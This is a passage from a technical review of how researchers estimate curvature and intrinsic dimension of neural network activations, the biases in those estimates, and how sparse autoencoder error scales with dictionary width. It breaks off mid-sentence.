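Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … give the neighbours' mean squared displacement from h along each principal direction. The share that lies outside the top d directions is

$$\text{rf}(K)=1-\frac{\sum_{i\le d}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Multi-scale curvature compares this residual share in a wide neighbourhood and a narrow one:

$$\kappa_{\text{ms}}(h)=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{rf}(200)-\text{rf}(30)\bigr).$$

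On a flat surface, d tangent directions should fit the smaller and larger neighbourhoods equally well, so the difference in fit should be close to zero. On a curved surface, more of the variance falls outside those directions as the neighbourhood widens. The layer's curvature estimate is the average of this difference over its activations.

An arc of a circle shows what the number means. Let the circle have radius R, and let the neighbours of a point spread evenly along the arc up to a distance s on either side. A neighbour at distance t lies about t along the tangent line and t²/(2R) off it. Averaging the squares of these displacements gives s²/3 along the line and s⁴/(20R²) off it, so the residual share is about

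$$\frac{s^4/(20R^2)}{s^2/3}=\frac{3}{20}\left(\frac{s}{R}\right)^2.$$

The share is 0.006 for neighbours within 0.2R and 0.024 for neighbours within 0.4R. With these two neighbourhoods, the multi-scale curvature would be 0.018. The factor is 3/20 when displacements are measured from h itself. Measuring them from the neighbours' average position, as ordinary PCA does, would reduce the factor to 1/15.

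Multi-scale curvature has no units because its formula contains only the ratio s/R. Multiplying every activation by ten divides the true curvature, 1/R, by ten but leaves this measure unchanged. The measure therefore describes how much the surface bends across a typical neighbourhood of the sample. With a larger sample from the same surface, the 200 nearest neighbours would be closer and the measure would fall.

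Noise lowers the curvature estimate. Suppose it adds 0.0004R² to the mean squared displacement in each direction, a typical displacement of 0.02R. The residual shares for an arc in the plane then become about 0.034 in the narrow neighbourhood and 0.030 in the wide one. Noise accounts for more of the spread in the narrow neighbourhood, so the wide share minus the narrow share is negative, and the estimator returns zero even though the curve bends.

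Going from 30 to 200 neighbours makes the neighbourhood nearly seven times as wide on a curve, but only about 10% wider in 20 dimensions, by the counting rule that underlies TwoNN. The part of the residual caused by bending then grows by about a fifth in 20 dimensions. Sampling effects can easily be larger, since 20 directions fitted to 30 neighbours capture at least two-thirds of the variance whatever the cloud's shape.

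### Tangent variation and heterogeneity

When a surface bends, its tangent planes tilt from place to place, and tangent variation measures this tilt. Zaher and colleagues fitted a d-dimensional tangent plane at each activation using its 50 nearest neighbours, then compared that plane with the planes at the activation's five nearest neighbours.

Two d-dimensional planes have d angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the best-matching pair of directions, one from each plane. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. For activations i and j, with principal angles θ₁ to θ_d, the measure is the mean squared sine:

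$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{p=1}^{d}\sin^2\theta_p.$$

Each compared pair of tangent planes has a score that ranges from 0, if the planes are parallel, to 1, if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The layer's tangent variation is the average score over all the compared pairs.

On an arc of radius R, the tangent lines at two points a distance s apart meet at an angle of s/R. With s = 0.2R, the squared sine of that angle is about 0.04. If a 20-dimensional surface curved this much in one direction and was flat in the other 19, the average squared sine across all 20 directions would be 0.002. The average can therefore be low even when the surface bends sharply in one direction. A high average may mean that the tangent planes were estimated inaccurately from 50 noisy neighbours.

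*Manifold Hypothesis* describes a related check that fits planes at a single point over successive radii and compares them to test whether the plane depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Tangent variation instead tests whether the plane changes with position.

Multi-scale curvature and tangent variation have a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of the Gemma models, so Zaher and colleagues treat them as two measures of the same property. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both measures use local PCA on the same graph of neighbours with the same d, so some of the correlation could come from shared errors.

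The remaining geometric measure, heterogeneity, describes variation in dimension rather than bending. It is the standard deviation of the local TwoNN estimates among an activation's 50 nearest neighbours, averaged over the layer. A high value suggests that the number of independent directions changes over short distances, as it might where patches of different dimensions meet. Random error always adds some spread, because even with 100 independent ratios, an estimate of a dimension of 20 is accurate only to within about 2. Dropping the extreme activations also affected heterogeneity more than any other measure, especially in early layers.

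### Fitting the principal curvatures

In *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, Kaufman and Azencot made the full second-order fit feasible for VGG and ResNet image classifiers by generating 1,024 slightly altered copies of each photograph and passing them all through the network. The copies were needed because even neighbouring photographs in a dataset are far apart. At any layer, the activations of the copies form a small, dense patch around the activation of the original.

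They made the copies using singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Removing every possible combination of the ten weakest patterns gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images. These neighbourhoods were denser than those they obtained from real neighbours or from operations such as rotation and scaling.

The fit then follows an algorithm called Curvature Aware Manifold Learning. It splits the space around the activation into d tangent directions, with d taken from TwoNN, and D − d perpendicular ones, where D is the ambient dimension. If u is a displacement within the tangent plane, the surface's height f in one perpendicular direction is approximately

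$$f(u)\approx f(0)+g^{\top}u+\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Hu.$$

Linear regression on the neighbours gives the slope g and the matrix H. The eigenvalues of H are the principal curvatures, the amounts by which the surface bends along its d main axes in that perpendicular direction. Each point has d(D − d) of them, and Kaufman and Azencot average their absolute values to get one figure per layer. They checked their code on spheres and ellipsoids that had known curvature and only two dimensions. Its error quickly approached zero as they added samples.

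Each artificial neighbour is the original photograph minus some combination of ten fixed patterns, so the neighbours all lie in a flat, ten-dimensional region before the network acts on them. The very low curvature that Kaufman and Azencot measured at the input is therefore largely a result of the method. Their results are best read as measurements of how much the network bends small flat patches, which may differ from the shape of the cloud formed by real photographs. The method is also hard to apply to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious equivalent of a photograph with slightly less detail.

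### The bending of a path

Some papers use "curvature" for the turning of a path through activation space. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, followed the last-layer activations of Qwen3-4B, a language model, from word to word through written stories. If h_t is the activation for word t, the steps into and out of it are

$$a=h_t-h_{t-1},\qquad b=h_{t+1}-h_t,$$

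and the trajectory curvature at that word is

$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

This is 0 if the path carries straight on, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses.

A path can zigzag across a flat surface, so trajectory curvature reveals little about the curvature of the surface itself. For example, a sequence of activations drawn independently from a flat, high-dimensional cloud has a trajectory curvature of about 1.5, because a step away from the cloud's centre tends to be followed by a step back towards it. Trajectory curvature also depends on the order of the words, which estimators of surface curvature ignore.

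He and colleagues applied the same formula to the path that one word's representation takes through successive layers. They also divided the path's total length by the straight-line distance between its ends, which gives 1 for a straight path and about 1.41 for two equal steps at a right angle. Both measures fell at the last word of a sentence. The path from word to word also turned least there, after turning more sharply just before the last word.

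These dips remained after He and colleagues accounted for the word's position in the story and for several estimates of processing difficulty. Punctuation may still contribute to the dips. The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in a word, including any attached punctuation, so the vector for a sentence's last word is partly the vector for a full stop. They tested only one model, on English stories.

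### Distance measured by predictions

All the surface estimators so far use straight-line distance between activations. An alternative is to measure distance by how much the model's next-token predictions change. The Fisher–Rao metric defines this distance precisely for small steps.

Let p be the model's vector of next-token probabilities for activation h, and let J be the matrix of rates at which each token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes with each coordinate of h. For a small step δ, the squared length is

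$$\delta^{\top}G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^{\top}\bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\bigr)J.$$

G is called a pullback metric because it carries a distance between predictions back to the activations that produced them. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* shows that half the squared length of a step under G approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the step. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

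With three possible tokens, the possible predictions form a flat triangle, which is two-dimensional because any two of the probabilities determine the third. Under the Fisher–Rao metric, the same triangle has the geometry of one-eighth of a sphere of radius 2, so it is curved but still two-dimensional.

The same thing happens in activation space. Smooth stretching leaves the number of coordinates alone, provided it shrinks no direction to nothing, but curvature depends on how the stretching varies from place to place. (A finite-sample estimate of dimension could also change somewhat, because a new distance would pick out different nearest neighbours.)

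The stretching varies greatly. If only two tokens are possible, the squared length of a step is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so a step that changes the scores by the same amount is only a fifth as long at 99%. As the model approaches certainty, nearly all distances shrink to zero. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* suggests adding a small multiple of the ordinary metric to prevent this.

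Computing J for every activation in a large model requires a lot of processing. Zaher and colleagues used the pullback metric as motivation but did not compute it, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds* also measures curvature in neighbourhoods defined by Euclidean distance. The profiles below therefore describe the shape of activations under Euclidean distance.

### Curvature from layer to layer

In both Gemma 2 models, Zaher and colleagues found that multi-scale curvature and tangent variation rise through the early layers and then level off, while intrinsic dimension and heterogeneity peak near the middle of the network and decline towards the end. Curvature therefore stays high in the late layers even as dimension falls.

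*Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports different results for six smaller GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Its main measure is also the share of local variance outside the principal directions, but at a single neighbourhood size. The values were around 0.00001 and broadly stable across layers, which the paper takes as evidence of a smooth surface that its tangent planes fit closely. Such small values call for some caution, because about 1,800 activations per layer leave neighbourhoods sparse in 20 dimensions, and a fit with nearly as many directions as neighbours leaves almost no residual even if the surface is strongly curved. The values are not comparable with the Gemma measurements, which had far more activations available and are a different quantity because they subtract one neighbourhood's residual from another's.

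Kaufman and Azencot studied six VGG and ResNet image classifier designs, each trained on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all 12 networks, the average curvature rose sharply after the input, stayed around 0.1 for most of the network, and jumped at the output. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output.

Three effects could contribute to the final jump in curvature without the network having folded its activations into a more complicated shape. First, the jump occurs across a linear layer, which can amplify an existing bend but cannot bend a flat surface. Squeezing a parabola to a tenth of its width, for example, multiplies the curvature at its lowest point by 100. Second, principal curvature has units of inverse length, so shrinking all the activations raises it. Third, the output of a ten-class network has only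 ten coordinates, so the average there covers far fewer perpendicular directions than in the layer before.

Still, the later part of the profile depends on training. In VGG networks with random weights, curvature matched that of the trained networks for about half the depth and then fell, almost to zero in the final layers. ResNets with random weights had constant curvature until a sharp drop at the output. Among trained networks, those whose curvature jumped more at the end, relative to its average, tended to classify more accurately.

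Kaufman and Azencot also tested whether the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension can serve as a proxy for curvature, as Ansuini and colleagues had supposed, and found that it could not in ResNet18. The relative gap was high in both of the first two layers, but curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second. Towards the end of the network, the gap and curvature had a weak inverse relationship.

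## How much do the estimates depend on the method, the sample and the scale?

Estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers of nearly every network that researchers have measured. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the dimension itself cannot rise from layer to layer, so the estimates must reflect something else. Their argument has a gap, but it shows how much the estimates depend on measurement conditions.

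### Why dimension should not rise

A function f is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear layers, convolutions, pooling, normalisation and activation functions such as ReLU, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest restricting the result to such inputs in that case.

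Consider all the activations within a small distance r of a point x. After a Lipschitz layer, they all lie within a distance Lr of f(x). The larger ball around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball around x:

$$P_{\text{after}}(f(x),\,Lr)\ \ge\ P_{\text{before}}(x,\,r).$$

Pointwise dimension is the limit of log P divided by log r as r shrinks, where P is the probability in a ball of radius r. Since log r is negative for small r, more probability in the ball means a lower dimension. The factor L doesn't affect the limit, because log(Lr) = log L + log r and log L becomes negligible. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most the dimension at x, so a layer can flatten a surface into a curve but can't do the reverse.

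TwoNN estimates for standard image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, still rise in the early layers. The proof works at a single point, so it holds even if the data lie on a union of manifolds, such as a separate surface for each class of image. Pooling those surfaces might confuse the estimator, but Schulte and Rügamer also found rising estimates for single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34.

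Schulte and Rügamer conclude that, strictly speaking, a language model's activations have dimension zero at every layer. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, so any activation in the cloud has some positive probability c of its own. A ball of radius r around that activation therefore has probability P of at least c, however small r is. As r shrinks to zero, log P stays at least log c while log r goes to minus infinity, so the ratio log P / log r, whose limit is the dimension, goes to zero. They don't extend this argument to images, because one picture can change smoothly into another, and they regard the rounding of pixel values as a technicality.

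### What happens at a finite scale

Both results concern the limit of zero distance, and no sample comes close to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, but a typical study samples 10,000 to 50,000. The zero dimension would appear only at distances so short that each ball contained a single sequence. At the distances between sampled activations, the possible sequences can still spread in many directions, as the separate dots of a printed photograph cover a page.

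A Lipschitz layer can raise the estimated dimension of data without raising its true dimension. For example, suppose a layer stretches a line of length 1 to length 100 and folds it into 100 rows that fill a unit square, with a gap of 0.01 between rows. This map is Lipschitz with L = 100, and its image is still one-dimensional. With 100 points sampled from the folded line, TwoNN returns roughly 2, because a typical nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away and usually lies on a different row. With a million points, the nearest neighbours lie on the same row, and TwoNN returns 1. On the unfolded line, it would return 1 with either sample size.

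Stretching alone can have the same effect. Given 100 points from a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, an estimator returns a dimension of 1. If a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, the estimate rises to 2, although the strip was already two-dimensional. Networks could easily do this by amplifying the previous layer's tiny differences between inputs.

Rising estimates can therefore be accurate despite the theorem, as counts of the directions in which activations vary at the distance of the measured neighbours. This may even be the more useful quantity for compression, because a sparse autoencoder has a finite number of atoms and so also works at a finite resolution. If it had only enough atoms to place one every 0.05 units across the square, the folded line would be about as hard to cover as the square.

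However, this defence departs from the usual meaning of intrinsic dimension, because a single coordinate still locates any point on the folded line, whatever TwoNN returns. The defence also makes the estimate depend on both the layer and the sample, since a larger sample brings the neighbours closer together. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable new estimator should at least give estimates that never increase across Lipschitz layers. This requirement is sensible for an estimator of the small-scale limit, but a good finite-scale estimator ought to fail it on the folded line.

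The argument has a second gap when applied to language models. The proof assumes that each measured activation is a function of the corresponding activation in the layer before. This holds for an image classifier if researchers measure the whole layer. Studies of language models usually measure only the last token, whose activation also depends on all the earlier tokens. Suppose every sequence in a sample ends in the word "bank". Leaving aside any encoding of position, the last token starts as the same vector in every sequence, so its activations form a single point. After one attention layer, the last token has mixed in a different context in each sequence, and the activations spread out. The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence's activations, but the dimension of the last token's activations can still grow from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence on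 earlier tokens, yet they treat rising last-token estimates as a contradiction.

### What the estimates follow instead

To find out what drives the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and measured the distances from each last-token activation to its neighbours. In the early layers, the 1st and 2nd neighbours moved away by about the same amount as the 32nd and 64th. This brings the ratios of distances closer to 1, which raises the estimates. For example, if the first two neighbours move from distances of 10 and 11 to distances of 20 and 21, the TwoNN estimate rises from 10.5 to 20.5. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

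Schulte and Rügamer concluded that the growing distances, and therefore the estimates, very likely result from the activation vectors getting longer with depth. The lengths grew in a pattern that closely matched the neighbour distances. The ambient dimension cannot explain the growth, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The average cosine similarity between activations (how closely their directions agree) also changed little with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

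An estimate rises when near and far squared distances grow by the same amount, which happens when activations gain new differences along many independent directions. If these differences make up a share q of the squared distance between neighbours, an estimate of d rises to about d/(1 − q), so it doubles when they make up half. Expansion alone can't explain the rise, because it doesn't change the ratios between distances. If every activation doubles in length, distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 22. In four image classifiers, activations also tended to get shorter with depth, but the estimates still rose early on. The measured distances explain the rise arithmetically, but they are compatible with a real increase in the number of directions at that scale.

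Schulte and Rügamer's other candidate is the spread of variance across straight directions. Let p_i be the share of a layer's total variance that lies along its i-th principal direction. The spectral entropy (they use the name von Neumann entropy) is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

This measure is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and log m if m directions share it equally. In the language models, it rose strongly over the first layers and fell later, closely resembling the dimension estimates. The match was similar in convolutional image classifiers and vision transformers. The paper therefore suggests reading the published profiles as changes in how widely variance spreads over linear directions, rather than in the dimension of a curved surface.

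The variance spectrum doesn't determine the estimated dimension, since Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian imitation of a VGG-16 layer had the same spectral entropy as the real layer but a far higher estimated dimension. The spectrum could still account for much of the change in the estimate from one layer to the next. If it does, a correlation between estimated dimension and compression error might really be a correlation with linear spread. Spectral entropy would be a natural addition to the four geometric measures in Zaher and colleagues' Gemma study, which are all based on near neighbours.

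### Too few points in too many dimensions

Even as finite-scale measurements, the estimates have known biases. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the MLE. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing the MLE's neighbour count did not remove it. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger ambient space hardly changed either estimate, so the bias comes from the dimension of the ball rather than the number of coordinates.

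In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. A ball at the centre of a 20-dimensional cloud needs a radius about 65% of the cloud's to contain one of 5,000 points on average. In 50 dimensions it needs 84%. Most points lie close to the edge, so a large part of a ball that size around them is empty space outside the cloud. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance than the counting rule assumes, which makes the estimate too low. A larger sample helps very little, since even with 50,000 points in 20 dimensions the ball needs a radius 58% of the cloud's.

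Researchers often treat their estimates as lower bounds and compare only how they rise and fall across layers. This is reasonable if the bias is similar at every layer. But a bias that increases with dimension lowers the peaks more than the troughs, and layers also differ in how evenly their activations spread, which can also make the bias vary. Still, the bias can't explain every low estimate, because TwoNN gave a very large estimate for the Gaussian imitation of VGG-16's activations, which shows that it can return high values when a point cloud extends in many directions.

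Uneven density has a similar effect to an edge. Suppose that activations fill 20 dimensions, but their density around a point falls as the fifth power of distance across the range of its neighbours. The number of neighbours within a distance r then grows as r^15, so the estimate is 15 instead of 20. In 20 dimensions the second neighbour is typically only a few per cent farther away than the first, so the density needs to drop by only about 16% between them to have this effect.

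Extremely long or short activation vectors seem to have little effect on the estimates for the Gemma models. Zaher and colleagues found nearly identical profiles for dimension, multi-scale curvature and tangent variation whether or not they dropped such vectors.

Noise is harder to deal with. The usual remedy is to look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant. This is good evidence that the estimate is right if the points come from a single surface with added noise. It is weaker evidence for text, where a wider neighbourhood may include activations of a different word.

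Estimators that share an assumption can agree and still be wrong. TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE all assume constant local density, so an edge or a density gradient will bias their estimates in the same direction. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) groups estimators by the geometric information they use, and encourages practitioners to consider recent methods instead of relying on familiar ones.

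### The choice of words

In August 2026, Osman and colleagues showed that the number of different final words in a sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. They applied GRIDE with K = 128 to the final-token activations of Qwen3-8B for 10,000 passages that ended in a noun and 10,000 that ended in a preposition. The nouns had a higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition passages in only about 43. When the researchers restricted each group to 25 final words, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

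The reversal occurs because activations of the same word in different contexts tend to lie closer to one another than to activations of other words. Suppose a sample of N activations contains n different final words, each appearing m = N/n times. If K is smaller than m, all K neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once K/2 reaches m, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime.

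The change from local to global begins when K equals m, which means that the number of distinct words is

$$n=\frac{N}{K}.$$

For N = 10,000 and K = 128, this is about 78 words, and the change is complete at about twice that, 156. The 43 prepositions average 233 passages each, so most of their neighbourhoods can contain just one word. The 2,600 nouns average fewer than four passages each, so nearly all their neighbours must be other nouns. The original comparison was between how much single prepositions vary with context and how varied the noun vocabulary is. After matching, both estimates were local, which makes the comparison fair but limits the conclusion to how much a single preposition or noun varies with context.

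Osman and colleagues tested the rule on eleven samples of 10,000 passages each, ranging from one noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 different nouns. Each passage was four sentences of Wikipedia text, cut off at the target noun. When they plotted estimated dimension against K/m, the curves for their six neighbour counts nearly coincided and changed regime at the predicted point, with no fitted parameters. The same change appeared with the MLE, in seven other models, and in samples that mixed nouns with other parts of speech.

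In the local regime, samples with fewer distinct words have higher estimates, perhaps because more passages per word reveal more of the ways context can change it. In the global regime, estimates instead rise with the number of distinct words, until adding more makes almost no difference. Researchers who want a stable estimate can therefore aim for the upper end of the global regime, though that estimate describes the vocabulary as a whole.

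The rule depends on activations clustering by word, which they do less in deeper layers. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the nearest neighbours shared the same word. In the final layers of the most varied samples, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above chance. So a fixed sample can move from one regime towards the other as it passes through the network. At the transition point, Osman and colleagues saw a sharp second peak in the late layers, which they attribute to this change of neighbours. Late peaks in other studies may need rechecking for the same reason. The mid-layer peak was much more robust, appearing in both regimes and at every neighbour count.

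In ordinary running text, a layer's average combines local estimates for some tokens with global estimates for others, because some words are much more common than others. In a sample of 50,000 tokens, a very common word might appear 2,000 times and a rare one once. Zaher and colleagues used such text for the Gemma models and didn't match the vocabulary. They used the same text at every layer, so differences in word choice can't directly explain differences between their layers. But if clustering by word weakens with depth in Gemma as it does in Qwen, the mix of local and global estimates still changes from layer to layer.

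### One smooth surface or many pieces

All these estimators return a number whether or not the activations lie on a smooth surface. If the activations lie on several surfaces of different dimension, the number also depends on the rule for combining those dimensions. Suppose half of a layer's activations lie on surfaces of dimension 5 and half on surfaces of dimension 35. The average of the true dimensions is 20, but TwoNN returns 8.75 because it averages log ratios. The Hausdorff dimension, the other definition that Schulte and Rügamer use, is the largest dimension in the union, which is 35, and none of these three numbers describes the layer well.

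The evidence for uneven dimension is strongest in the embedding table. Robinson and colleagues estimated the local dimension around GPT-2's tokens and found a distribution with at least three distinct peaks. They also tested a looser model than a manifold, which allows for noise around a smooth surface by letting the dimension around a token fall with distance, but not rise. They found significant increases, which violate this model, in GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, though not in Pythia 6.9B. The irregular tokens were often word fragments or tokens that can appear only at the start of a word. Llemma and Mistral share a token set, yet their results differed considerably, so the irregularities seem to come from training and not just from how the tokeniser divides text.

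*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* accepts this finding for the embedding table but proposes that activations from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth manifold. It cites its low dimension estimates as confirmation, but these are weak support for smoothness because a union of separate pieces would produce them too. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the embedding table is not a manifold, sequences of embedded tokens can't form a manifold at two consecutive lengths, so a longer context doesn't permanently remove the irregularities. Their proof covers embedded tokens placed side by side, before any layer has mixed them. Whether the residual stream at a middle layer is smooth remains open, and a counting test like theirs on contextual activations would be more informative than another dimension estimate.

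### False curvature in flat clouds

Errors in the dimension estimate carry over into curvature, because Zaher and colleagues took the number of tangent directions from TwoNN. Multi-scale curvature is the share of squared displacement outside those directions among 200 neighbours, minus the same share among 30. If TwoNN returns 20 for a flat cloud that has 100 dimensions, the surplus dimensions add more to the share among 200 than to the share among 30, so the cloud appears curved. This happens because 30 neighbours span at most 30 directions, and the best 20 capture most of their spread, while 200 neighbours can span all 100.

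The figures below come from an original, unpublished calculation. It assumes an exactly flat cloud of points, with neighbours at equal distances in random directions, and a tangent count of 20. The eigenvalues come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard approximation for large random samples.

| True dimension of the flat cloud | Share outside 20 directions, 30 neighbours | Share outside 20 directions, 200 neighbours | Apparent multi-scale curvature |
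|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The curvature measure is correct when the number of tangent dimensions is correct. But if a flat cloud has 25 dimensions and TwoNN estimates 20, the apparent curvature is 0.10, which might well be more than real bending would produce. In 20 dimensions, going from 30 to 200 neighbours increases the share of displacement due to bending by only about a fifth. A surface that bends enough to put 0.10 of the displacement outside its tangent plane among 30 neighbours would therefore put only about 0.12 outside it among 200.

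Noise can also make flat data look curved. It hid the curvature in the earlier example of an arc in a plane, but there it had only one direction to spread into besides the arc's own, while activations have thousands of extra directions. Suppose the data lie on a flat 20-dimensional patch, and noise spread thinly over thousands of other directions supplies 10% of the squared displacement among 30 neighbours. The same kind of calculation then gives an apparent curvature of about 0.04. If the noise supplies 30%, the apparent curvature is about 0.14.

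Repeated words may add to the problem. If a word appears 100 times in the sample, the 30 nearest neighbours of one occurrence can all be occurrences of the same word, but at least 101 of its 200 nearest neighbours must be other words. The larger neighbourhood then spans several clusters, so the share outside the tangent directions can jump even if every cluster is flat.

TwoNN tends to underestimate dimension by more as dimension grows, so false curvature should be greatest in high-dimensional layers. This could partly explain why dimension and curvature tend to rise together in the Gemma models. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because measured curvature stays high in the late layers while the dimension estimates fall. Tangent variation is subject to the same error, because planes fitted to different sets of 50 neighbours in a flat cloud will tilt at random if the cloud has more dimensions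 than the planes.

For a separate experiment, Zaher and colleagues built 13 exactly flat artificial point clouds with between 4 and 16 dimensions, but they reported no curvature estimates for them. Running both curvature measures on those clouds, and on flat clouds with 25 to 100 dimensions and realistic noise, would take little work and give a baseline to subtract from the Gemma values.

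## How does a sparse autoencoder's error change as its dictionary grows?

The geometric account makes its main prediction about one number, the rate at which an SAE's error falls as its dictionary gets wider. Gao and colleagues gave the standard description of this fall in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs of many widths on a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, until further training stopped helping. In its simplest form, their scaling law says that the error L at a fixed sparsity is a power of the width:

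$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}.$$

Here A(k) sets the overall level of the error, and the width exponent α(k) sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. Each doubling of the dictionary multiplies the error by 2^(−α(k)). With an exponent of 0.181, each doubling reduces the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 46 times as many atoms.

The law fitted much better after Gao and colleagues added a term that doesn't depend on width, the floor B(k):

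$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k).$$

Their fitted constants give

$$A(k)\approx 0.61\,k^{0.26},\qquad \alpha(k)=0.017+0.042\ln k,\qquad B(k)\approx 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

With 50 active latents, the exponent is 0.181 and the floor, the error that a wider dictionary cannot reduce, is about 0.19. The formula then gives an error of 0.48 for 16,384 atoms, of which 0.29 is reducible. At about a million atoms, the reducible part falls to 0.14, so the floor makes up more than half of the error.

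Error falls faster with dictionary size when more latents are active. The scaling exponent rises from 0.16 with k = 32 active latents to 0.22 with k = 128, while the error floor falls only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. The scaling law applies only while k is small compared with the ambient dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension.

Leaving out the floor can make the fitted exponent much too low. A plain power law through the formula's errors at 16,384 and 131,072 atoms has an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.181. The exponent also depends on the type of SAE and on the network. TopK SAEs had steeper scaling than ReLU ones, and larger models in the GPT-4 family had lower exponents.

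### Noise as an explanation for the floor

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, because a wide enough SAE could in principle memorise every activation. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that an SAE improves more slowly on the less structured ones, with pure noise as the extreme case.

When SAEs with k = 32 were trained on random Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates, the same number as in GPT-2 small, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.04 as width increased. The exponent for real GPT-2 small activations was about 0.26. At these rates, a 64-fold increase in width removes 15% of the error on the Gaussian vectors and 66% on the real activations. If activations contained one component whose error fell slowly and another whose error fell quickly, the total error curve would flatten and appear to have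 a floor, even though the error in both components was still falling.

The experiment makes this explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain anything like Gaussian noise. It is relevant to the geometric account because a Gaussian cloud is flat and extends in all 768 dimensions, so an SAE can improve very slowly as its dictionary grows even when the data has no curvature.

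### Gemma Scope and its training budgets

Most later work on SAE error uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsities. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Zaher and colleagues studied the 844 SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

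Every layer of the 2B model has SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, and every layer of the 9B model has SAEs with 16,384 and 131,072. Only layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model have all seven widths, up to about a million atoms. Two other layers in each model have the two standard widths plus the million-atom one. The remaining layers have only two widths, too few to estimate a scaling exponent separately from an error floor.

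The SAEs also had different amounts of training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n to the power 0.65 on GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues applied this rule to the million-atom SAEs, taking the 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs as sufficient. Extending their calculation to the other widths gives:

| Atoms | Tokens used (billions) | Tokens needed (billions) | Share of need |
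|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 6 | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 | 10 | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 | 15 | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 60 | 27% |

The widest SAEs had about a quarter of the tokens they needed, and the next widest had an even smaller share. These shares are approximate because the rule for how many tokens an SAE needs comes from TopK SAEs on a different model.

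Undertraining of this kind can make the error appear to have a floor when it doesn't. Suppose that fully trained SAEs with 16,384, 131,072 and about a million atoms would have errors of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.14, which follow a power law with no floor. If training stops early and leaves the two wider SAEs at 0.22 and 0.17, a curve fitted to the three points has a floor of about 0.09.

Zaher and colleagues accept that the schedule affects the absolute values of their exponents, but argue that it doesn't affect whether geometry predicts the differences between layers. This is true of these particular SAEs. However, Gao and colleagues noticed that earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If Gemma behaves the same way, a fixed token budget leaves some layers further from convergence than others, and differences in training speed could explain part of the variation in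 exponents.

### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the error vector itself, which they call dark matter. They asked how much of it a linear function of the original activation could predict, and split the error accordingly:

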